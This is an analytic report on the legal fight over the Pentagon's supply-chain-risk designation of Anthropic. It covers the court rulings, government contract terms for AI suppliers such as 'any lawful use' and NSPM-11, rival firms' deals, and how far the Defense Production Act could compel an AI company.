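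Lin held that Amodei's statements about the limits of military AI concerned a matter of great public interest, even though they arose from a contract negotiation. As evidence of the government's motive, she relied mainly on its own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed the company's conduct in the press as one of the reasons the risk it posed had risen. She also relied on timing. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years while praising the product, nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement.

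The government replied that it would have reached the same view of a company that quietly refused the contract. Lin was not persuaded, partly because the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model regardless of what the contract said. She took this as a concession that signing on 27 February would not have saved the company. This is one of the weaker steps in her reasoning, because Hegseth had told Amodei in person that signing would save it.

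Lin's reasoning about the size of the response was stronger. A government-wide ban and a boycott by every military contractor went far beyond what was needed to guard against a tampered model. She held that the measures would fail even under the more lenient test that courts apply when the government is managing its own contractors. She also recounted that the government's lawyer declined to answer yes or no when asked in court whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

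Lin held that due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, because the designation damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. She found no emergency that could excuse the lack of notice. An early hearing might have made a difference, because Michael's main technical fear rested on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

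The statute gave her further grounds. She read § 3252 as a law about covert acts and hacks, which does not reach a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to prevent misuse of the power:

- Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would do. He stated as much, but the record contains no sign that anyone considered an alternative.
- Congress was entitled to an explanation of the alternatives. Six committees received identical letters without one.
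- Under the Pentagon's own regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. It came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time.

Lin concluded that the stated reasons for the designation appeared to be a pretext. She also ruled that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, had cut off Anthropic without legal authority. Five others, including NASA, won on that claim because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision.

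Anthropic lost its separation of powers claim. It had argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave the president authority to order every agency to stop using one company's products. Lin answered that exceeding a statute does not by itself violate the Constitution, and that Anthropic had cited the relevant procurement laws only in passing. The loss made little practical difference, because she barred the agencies from carrying out the same order on the ground that it was retaliation. But this part of her ruling would not prevent a future president from giving such an order in polite language and with a stated security reason.

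The judge set aside the § 3252 designation, granted a permanent injunction, and refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. The Pentagon remained free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

The appeals court heard argument on 19 May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas was more interested in what Anthropic might deliver next, saying that the Pentagon would need a new model within three months and that it would be "totally different from the AI of today". Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg.

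Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. Bot Mutiny explains that they began with the text of the 2018 law, under which a risk exists when "any person" could "manipulate" how a product works, or how its maker designs it, and thereby "deny" users something it does. Anthropic is legally a person, it shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each version, and a model trained to refuse a task denies the user that function. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

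Anthropic had argued that it had no back door into a deployed model and could not turn it off remotely. The majority thought this missed the point, because the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would soon need another version from Anthropic.

This reading is awkward because every developer of a frontier model shapes the model's behaviour through training, and so creates the risk that Katsas described. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. Anthropic stood out because it had announced which military uses it would not support. The majority's defenders can say that such a company is more likely than its rivals to train a model to refuse those uses, and that a cautious buyer need not wait to find out. That is a sensible reason to choose another supplier, but the panel split on whether Congress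 meant it as a reason to declare the first supplier a security risk.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that Hegseth did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude to find a milder remedy, because he could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of doing so. The Pentagon had claimed urgency to skip advance notice. The majority held that any mistake in claiming urgency was harmless, since Anthropic received the supporting papers on 19 March and replied to them, and Hegseth refused on 3 June to change his mind. It also held that due process allowed the hearing to come after the exclusion when the department needed to move fast.

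On free speech, they agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety but found that this advocacy had not caused the company's exclusion from the supply chain. They found that the Pentagon had acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. Anthropic had not deceived anyone, and in her view Congress did not intend the law to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

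The majority's strongest point is that Congress wrote "any person" in the newer law where the older one has "an adversary", which suggests that it wanted to cover more people. But the change is also consistent with Henderson's reading. A rule limited to adversaries might miss a saboteur who works for an American company, and "any person" would cover him without treating open disagreement as sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that the law's legislative history supports a narrower reading of the threats it covers.

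### Where the two courts disagree

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252, and Lin had no power to decide what the 2018 law means. Anthropic can therefore be a supply chain risk under the 2018 law but not under § 3252. Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or was planning to, and both accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers.

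The two courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin was judging the president's directive, Hegseth's post and one designation together, and the abuse in the two posts influenced the judgment of all three. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only one exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Both findings could be right. The Pentagon may have dropped Claude over the contract, while the president and Hegseth added the wider penalties out of anger at what the company had said.

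That reconciliation works only partly, because the government drew its reasons for both designations from the Michael memo. Lin read Michael's complaints about the press as direct evidence of retaliation, while the majority thought the cause was Anthropic's refusal of the term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he offered to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. Amodei had also campaigned on AI safety for years without suffering for it. But Michael's memo supports Lin, since it lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company had become a threat. The majority's point that Anthropic's support for AI regulation played no part may well be true, but it does not fully answer Lin, because the speech she had in mind was Amodei's public criticism of the Pentagon's demands.

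The courts also differ on how urgent the matter was. Lin relied on the D.C. Circuit's own ruling of 18 August that the government should have given the Chinese company Hesai notice before labelling it a "Chinese military company". About five weeks later, the panel found Anthropic's case urgent enough to allow notice afterwards. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is odd if Claude was an urgent danger. If the Pentagon could wait that long to remove Claude, it could probably have waited a week or two for Anthropic's reply, even granting that pulling a model out of working systems overnight, during a war, could be more dangerous than leaving it there for a while.

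Lin and Katsas also disagreed about future models. Lin noted that the Pentagon decides whether and when to install each new version, so it had time to hear Anthropic's side before any altered model could reach its networks. In Katsas's view, the department must keep updating and would have to trust the company every time.

### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that the secretary had bypassed the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's ruling.

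A week later Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, joined former security officials and Catholic theologians in supporting the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Of the earlier outside briefs, the D.C. Circuit's opinion lists one for the government and fifteen for Anthropic, including one from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

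The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) reviewed its prospects in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*. He expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the panel's split and its broad reading give the other judges reason to reconsider the case.

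In California, the government appealed the March injunction on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED says appeals over both decisions could last years. If the appeals court for California agreed with Lin about the motive, two federal appeals courts would have explained the same four-page memo differently, and the Supreme Court might want to choose between them. Until a court orders otherwise, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on them.

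## What terms does the US government now ask of AI suppliers?

The "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic refused comes from a six-page AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January 2026. Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, which ran out on 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

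The memo does not include the standard language, and the department had not yet released it, according to a law firm's note on LexBlog. Hegseth came closest to explaining the idea in a speech on 12 January, when he defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" governing the department, which makes the law the only limit on use.

### How the clause differs from an ordinary licence

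Federal agencies normally buy commercial software under the seller's standard licence. The law firm Wiley makes this point in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026), writing about the General Services Administration's (GSA) pre-negotiated contracts, which agencies use to buy everyday products. An AI supplier's terms include its usage policy, so the agency may use the model only in ways that both the law and the policy allow.

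An "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's own limits on use, leaving only the law. Suppose an intelligence office has bought phone location records from a data broker and wants to use a model to work out who attended a protest. If the licence forbids mass surveillance of Americans, the office has to find another tool, even if its lawyers think the project is legal. With the clause, the lawyers' opinion is enough. Those lawyers work for the buyer, and if the project is classified, a court may never learn of it.

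The clause only grants permission. It does not require the supplier to build a model that is good at every lawful task, or to remove refusals learned in training. The government has therefore also asked for terms on who may change a model or switch it off.

### NSPM-11

President Trump set out many of the government's terms for AI suppliers in NSPM-11, which he signed on 5 June for all national security agencies. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes an offer of closer collaboration to companies that comply with the Pentagon's demands. The White House text focuses more on a supplier's power to interfere with a model already in service, and does not include the phrase "any lawful use".

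Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the test is capability, a supplier that could switch off a model would fail even if it promised never to do so. A copy of the weights on a government network should pass easily, but a model on the supplier's own cloud might not, because the supplier runs the filters and could tighten them.

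Agencies must also choose systems that are "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. The memorandum does not specify who should shape it, but an agency could cite this requirement to ask for a model that refuses less.

Under the memorandum, agencies must end contracts over a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, and they may terminate "for default" as well as for convenience. Termination for default treats the company as having broken its contract, which can make it liable for the cost of a replacement and hurt its chances of future work. The memorandum's long section of definitions does not include "pattern of conduct". Conduct is judged against the government's policies, so a company could keep every promise it had signed and still fail the test, for instance by repeatedly rejecting the same term in negotiations.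 However, Trump limited the order to what the law permits, and a court would probably not uphold a termination for default if the company had not broken its contract.

An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year if the agency needs the company for national security. Acceptable reasons include operational needs, testing and sharing threat intelligence. An agency could probably use Anthropic's Mythos model to search for software flaws under such a waiver. The agency head must report each waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

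Trump justified the order to buy from several suppliers by blaming earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Hegseth's January memo added a related technical requirement that program managers design AI systems so that another company can replace a component without the prime contractor's help. This is the least coercive of the new demands, since a buyer with a second supplier has less reason to force terms on the first. The demand also seems achievable. By mid-September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. If it finished by October, the replacement took about seven months.

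The memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's references to civil liberties and privacy law as "lip service".

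EPIC has a point, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds no new legal limits. The Fourth Amendment and the statutes on foreign intelligence still apply, but agencies can often buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a record of someone's life. The word "unauthorized" could add some protection, but the executive branch writes many of the authorisations. The memorandum also ends with a standard disclaimer that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

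### The guidance since June

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expected the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Agencies had until early September to produce a classified annex and a governance policy for AI in national security systems, and until early October to produce testing methods and revise procurement. The public and companies without clearances will not see the annex.

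The Pentagon's main published procurement guidance since then implements a different order, Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI". Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, sent out contract templates for this purpose on 20 October. Contracting staff must get enough information from a supplier to judge whether its language model is truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan". They may adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase. The templates Harper describes cover neither lawful use nor the power to switch off a model, but they give the government another reason to question how a supplier trains its models, since a value that a company considers a safety measure may look like ideology to an official.

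### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic. OpenAI published the main terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's two restrictions.

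OpenAI argued that its deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's earlier contract, mainly because it did not depend on a usage policy. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates and updates at its "full discretion". OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work with the government. The company says it can check for itself whether anyone crosses the red lines, and could terminate the contract if the government broke it. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, and told the government that it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

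OpenAI reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, and the contract does not cover on-device deployment. This is reassuring about a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so about a weapon that stays connected or headquarters software that selects targets for other machines to strike.

Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300 per cent in the days after the announcement. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment that forbids the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon accepted that this rules out deliberate tracking with commercially purchased personal data, so an office that set out to identify protesters from purchased location records would break the contract. It also affirmed that its intelligence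 agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

### Google, xAI and the others

Google amended an existing contract on 27 April to put its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Most of what is publicly known about the terms comes from the news site The Information, which cited one person familiar with the deal. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that the contract includes limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says the deal lacks the restrictions that Anthropic had insisted on.

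Both descriptions could be accurate if the limits state an intention that Google cannot enforce. Built In also reports that Google has no veto over how the government uses its models and must adjust safety settings and filters on request. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes a public complaint by Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, that his employer was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

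Google did not discuss the terms in its statement, which said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). More than 560 employees had just signed an open letter urging Google to refuse. The company can still choose what it builds for the military, even if it cannot control how the military uses Gemini. In February, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware.

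Much less is public about xAI's agreement. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) lists it with OpenAI's as covering classified work. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's and that only Anthropic refused. Fortune also notes that Google could defend its decision by citing the legal and business risks of refusing. The government's treatment of Anthropic had made those risks credible, so the later signatures are weak evidence that suppliers find the clause acceptable.

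The entries for OpenAI in this table follow its own account, and those for Google follow press reports.

| Supplier | Use permitted | Stated limits | Who enforces the limits | Who may change them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, no high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI, through its own safeguards, cleared staff and right to terminate; the Pentagon, through its own compliance | OpenAI controls the safeguards; changing the contract takes both parties |
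| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Limits on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without proper human oversight | Mainly the Pentagon, since Google has no veto | The government can require Google to adjust safety settings and filters |
| xAI | Any lawful use, in similar terms | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### Do the listed limits add anything to the law?

Sceptics can argue from the text of OpenAI's contract that its red lines forbid nothing that the law allows. The contract stops the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes that policy itself, and NSPM-11 ordered it to update the directive on autonomous weapons. The original surveillance term bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but only "as consistent with these authorities",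 meaning the laws and directives listed just before it. On this reading, OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused and attached a summary of existing law.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon must meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) highlights the contract's words "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", which carry no date. The contract does date one policy, the 25 January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but only in a sentence about testing systems before deployment. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which would normally mean whatever policy is in force at the time. OpenAI's argument is therefore reasonable for testing but weak for human control,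 which matters more.

A better argument for OpenAI's side is that even a term that merely repeats the law gives the supplier its own reason to object. People under secret surveillance can rarely sue, because they cannot prove that an agency is watching them. But if the surveillance breaches a contract, OpenAI's cleared staff might notice, and the company can terminate the deal. Courts also tend to avoid readings that leave part of a contract with no effect.

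The March amendment is the clearest candidate for a limit that goes beyond the law, because buying personal data is often legal. A government lawyer could argue that its opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", mean it prohibits only what is already illegal, but then there would have been little reason to mention commercial data. The amendment covers "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so it may not cover information about Americans that a model finds during an unrelated search, which was one of Amodei's worries.

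OpenAI's contract probably adds something to the Pentagon's obligations on purchased data but very little on autonomous weapons. Enforcing the contract is also a problem, because NSPM-11 tells agencies to make it impossible for a supplier to pull its model out of a system in daily use. If OpenAI did so more than once, that might count as a "pattern of conduct". The same could be true if it tightened its filters without approval. OpenAI signed the contract three months before the memorandum, and it is not clear how the Pentagon reconciles the two.

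### The clause for civilian agencies

On 6 March, a week after Hegseth's public order against Anthropic, GSA proposed a similar term for civilian purchases. A contractor would have had to grant an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The law firm Baker Botts explains that the clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including a supplier's safety policies. It gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to certify that its AI developer complied with the whole clause, even if their only contract was a click-through agreement the company could not negotiate.

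Companies objected, and GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June. The new licence, quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), was still irrevocable but lasted only as long as the contracted work and was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work". Contractors would not have to hand over model weights or source code, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

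Limiting the licence to the contracted work addresses much of a supplier's concern. An agency that bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could not use it under the same contract to monitor protesters, even if that were legal. A supplier could also read the scope before deciding whether to bid. Venable still advised AI companies to watch for contracts with a very broad scope. The industry won this limit on the licence in about three months through ordinary public comment.

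GSA released its final AI contract clause in October, and it took effect on the 19th. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause overrides any conflicting contractor policies, including usage policies, and terms of service. GSA issued it as a deviation from the standard procurement rules, and a formal rulemaking still has to follow.

### The White House Accord

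Four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion, Amodei joined the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

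None of the four layers deals with military access, lawful use or the power to switch off a model, so the accord left the Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's exclusion unchanged. It could still affect military work indirectly. The signatories agreed to monitor their models in deployment, but Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks. Suppliers will need more access than Anthropic had if the agreement covers such networks, and auditors will miss some of the most dangerous uses if it does not.

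## Can a government force a company to supply AI on the government's terms?

A company that dislikes the "any lawful use" clause can stay out of government work. The Defense Production Act (DPA) might take that choice away, because it lets the president order a company to accept a contract. Congress wrote it early in the Korean War, with factories and raw materials in mind. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, but Lawfare noted that within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply chain designation. No court has therefore decided how the act applies to a frontier model, so lawyers can only predict how one would rule.

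### What the Defense Production Act allows

Agencies most often use the Defense Production Act to give defence contracts priority. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may require a company to accept a defence contract it is capable of fulfilling, and to do that work before its other work. If an airline and the air force both want the same engine part, the air force gets it first. An AI supplier would have to serve the government before its other customers when computing power ran short. Rozenshtein (2026) says in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses this power for software and IT services.

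Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), a priority order carries one of two ratings, DO or the more urgent DX. The company must accept or reject a DO order in writing within 15 working days, and a DX order within 10. In an emergency the deadline can be as short as six hours. A company may refuse on a few grounds, but the Commerce Department can override them. Wilfully disobeying the rules is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

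The allocation power is broader and vaguer. It lets the president decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions, whenever he thinks national defence requires it. In the Korean War the government used it to ration copper and aluminium between military and civilian buyers. In the pandemic both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies. Presidents have otherwise rarely used it since the 1950s, according to research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, whom Rozenshtein cites. Controlling the civilian market in a material also requires a formal finding that the material is scarce and essential. President Trump made one for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020.

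The government can also use the act to demand information. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used this power to require AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it remains a useful precedent for the government because it makes it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. Reporting is, however, a much lighter obligation than supplying a product.

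Much of the act's recent use has involved no compulsion. In October 2026 the administration offered oil refineries up to $150 million, as announced in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In June, Trump invoked the act over shortages of rocket motors and guidance systems, and Reuters' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act for munitions, supply chains* (2026) describes this as a power to arrange voluntary agreements with industry. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned the act into "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", but his criticism is mainly about subsidies. Frequent subsidies under the act don't show that a president can dictate the terms on which a company sells its AI.

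### A law that keeps expiring

As of 5 December 2026 the act is in force, but most of it expires on 11 December. Congress postponed the expiry from 30 September in a stopgap funding law, which the president signed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress usually renews the act, but sometimes late. It lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025, and for ten months in 1990 and 1991, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

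The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably place orders under existing ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few sections never expire, including one that covers voluntary agreements. So after 11 December the government could still invite AI companies to cooperate under the act, but could not threaten them with a new compulsory order until Congress renewed the act.

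Congress has some influence over how presidents use the act because the act expires unless Congress renews it. When Hegseth threatened Anthropic, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the law to help him "extort American companies", and warned that misuse would destroy the act's support in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A House committee has since voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That limit may be weaker than it looks, because the president declares national emergencies himself and dozens are usually in force at once.

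### Four orders to one company

Suppose the president wants Claude for the Pentagon and Anthropic will not agree to the Pentagon's terms. He could order the company to supply the model as it is normally sold, the same model without the usage policy, a version retrained to stop refusing certain requests, or the model's weights.

An order to supply the model as it is now sold is the easiest to defend. The act covers anyone capable of doing the work, and Anthropic already sells Claude to government users. Anthropic probably could not avoid the order by announcing that it was leaving the defence market. The constitutional objections are also weak. The government would pay for what it received, so it would not be taking property without compensation, and Anthropic would not be expressing an opinion by selling an unchanged product to one more customer. But this order would not help Hegseth, because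 the two restrictions are part of Anthropic's terms of sale.

The government would need to order Claude without the usage policy, and lawyers disagree about whether it can. It can argue that this is the same product on different terms, because the weights do not change, and that the allocation power lets the president set "conditions". Anthropic can reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that nobody can buy Claude without them. The regulation helps Anthropic somewhat, because it lets a company refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". The government could answer that Anthropic has granted agencies exceptions since 2024, so its terms are negotiable. It could also have the Commerce Department override the refusal. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the act applies to AI, as saying that neither side's case is "a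 slam dunk". Rozenshtein himself thinks the broad wording on allocation favours the government. That seems right on the text, though using the allocation power to rewrite a seller's contract is quite different from using it to ration copper among buyers.

Anthropic would also struggle to argue that losing a contract term is compelled speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to hosting military recruiters because the armed forces then excluded openly gay people. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them, holding that the law regulated what the schools did and left them free to criticise the policy. Anthropic would be just as free to criticise the Pentagon. A retaliation claim might be stronger if officials had again said publicly that they were punishing the company for its views.

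The legal question is different if the president orders Anthropic to train a new model without certain refusals, because the company does not make that product. The regulation lets a company refuse an order for "an item not supplied". Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, believe they can compel a company to make things it does not normally make. Baker answers that if Congress had meant to grant that power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." The Supreme Court has also become reluctant to find sweeping powers in vague statutes, under what is known as the major questions doctrine. But the act defines "services" to include work needed for the "development" of a critical technology item, and retraining could fit that definition.

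The best recent precedent for the broad view is Trump's March 2020 order on General Motors. He told his health secretary to use the act to make the carmaker accept contracts for ventilators, which it had never sold. But General Motors had already agreed to build them with a medical company and did not challenge the order, so the case is weak evidence that a court would uphold a similar one.

Compelled speech is a serious objection to forced retraining. Anthropic publishes a document on the values it wants Claude to have, and could argue that choosing those values is a form of expression. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a web designer create wedding sites with a message she rejected. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated some of social media companies' choices about their feeds as protected speech, though several justices doubted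 how far this goes. No court has settled whether forced retraining would be compelled speech, and a judge might well see the refusal to plan an autonomous strike as a product feature that carries no message, like a speed limiter on a lorry.

The lawyers Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) say the February threat was probably the most expansive attempt at AI regulation in American history, because they read it as a demand that Anthropic redesign its safety architecture. That description would fit an order to retrain the model, but it is probably too strong, because Hegseth's known demand was for "all lawful uses", which concerns the contract.

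The most far-reaching order would demand the model's weights. The government could cite the act's definition of "materials", which includes products and related "technical information". It could not rely on the power to allocate "facilities", which the U.S. Code defines as buildings and other structures. The main difficulty is that the original act also had a Title II, which let the president requisition property, and Congress let it expire in 1953. If "allocate" already let the president take a company's most valuable asset, Title II would have been largely unnecessary. A smaller obstacle is that the regulation lets a company refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This would help a supplier that has never let its weights leave its own computers more than it would help Anthropic, which already hands models over for use on classified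 networks.

The government would also have to pay. The Fifth Amendment allows the state to take private property for public use only with just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The amount would depend on what the government took. A copy of the model weights for military use alone might be worth a large licence fee. If the state kept the only copy, or let the weights leak, it would destroy much of the value of Anthropic, which investors put at $380 billion in February 2026. The duty to pay would not prevent the taking, so Anthropic could lose control of its weights in a week and then spend years in court over the price.

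A company that received any of these orders would probably obey under protest and ask a court for an emergency halt, as Bullock expects. But Baker observes that merely having such a power is sometimes enough for the government to get a result "through consultation without invoking the law". An uncertain power can therefore be very useful to the government as long as nobody tests it.

### Seized plants and the steel case

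Besides ordering goods, governments have taken over companies. In September 1918, the US War Department took over the Smith & Wesson gun factory in Massachusetts after the company rejected a ruling by the wartime labour board. In April 1944, soldiers carried Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his Chicago office because he too had defied a labour board. President Roosevelt's administration took over dozens of other businesses during the Second World War, including coal mines and an aircraft plant.

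Congress had authorised many of these seizures by statute, and owners could claim compensation. After the army took over a laundry in Omaha, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) that the government owed the owner for lost customers as well as for the building and machines. An AI company whose customers left during a government takeover could make a similar claim.

President Truman tried to do without a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has had more influence since. He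 sorted presidential acts into three categories:

- The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends on circumstances.
- When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on what the Constitution gives him alone.

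Truman fell into the last category, because Congress had considered giving presidents this kind of seizure power in 1947 and decided against it.

Most arguments about compelling an AI company depend on which of Jackson's categories applies. An order for the model as sold belongs in the first. An order to retrain it belongs there only if the DPA covers new products. Seizing the weights without statutory authority would probably belong in the third, because Congress let the DPA's requisition power lapse in 1953. Truman still had that power when he seized the steel mills, but his lawyers told the court that its procedure was "much too cumbersome".

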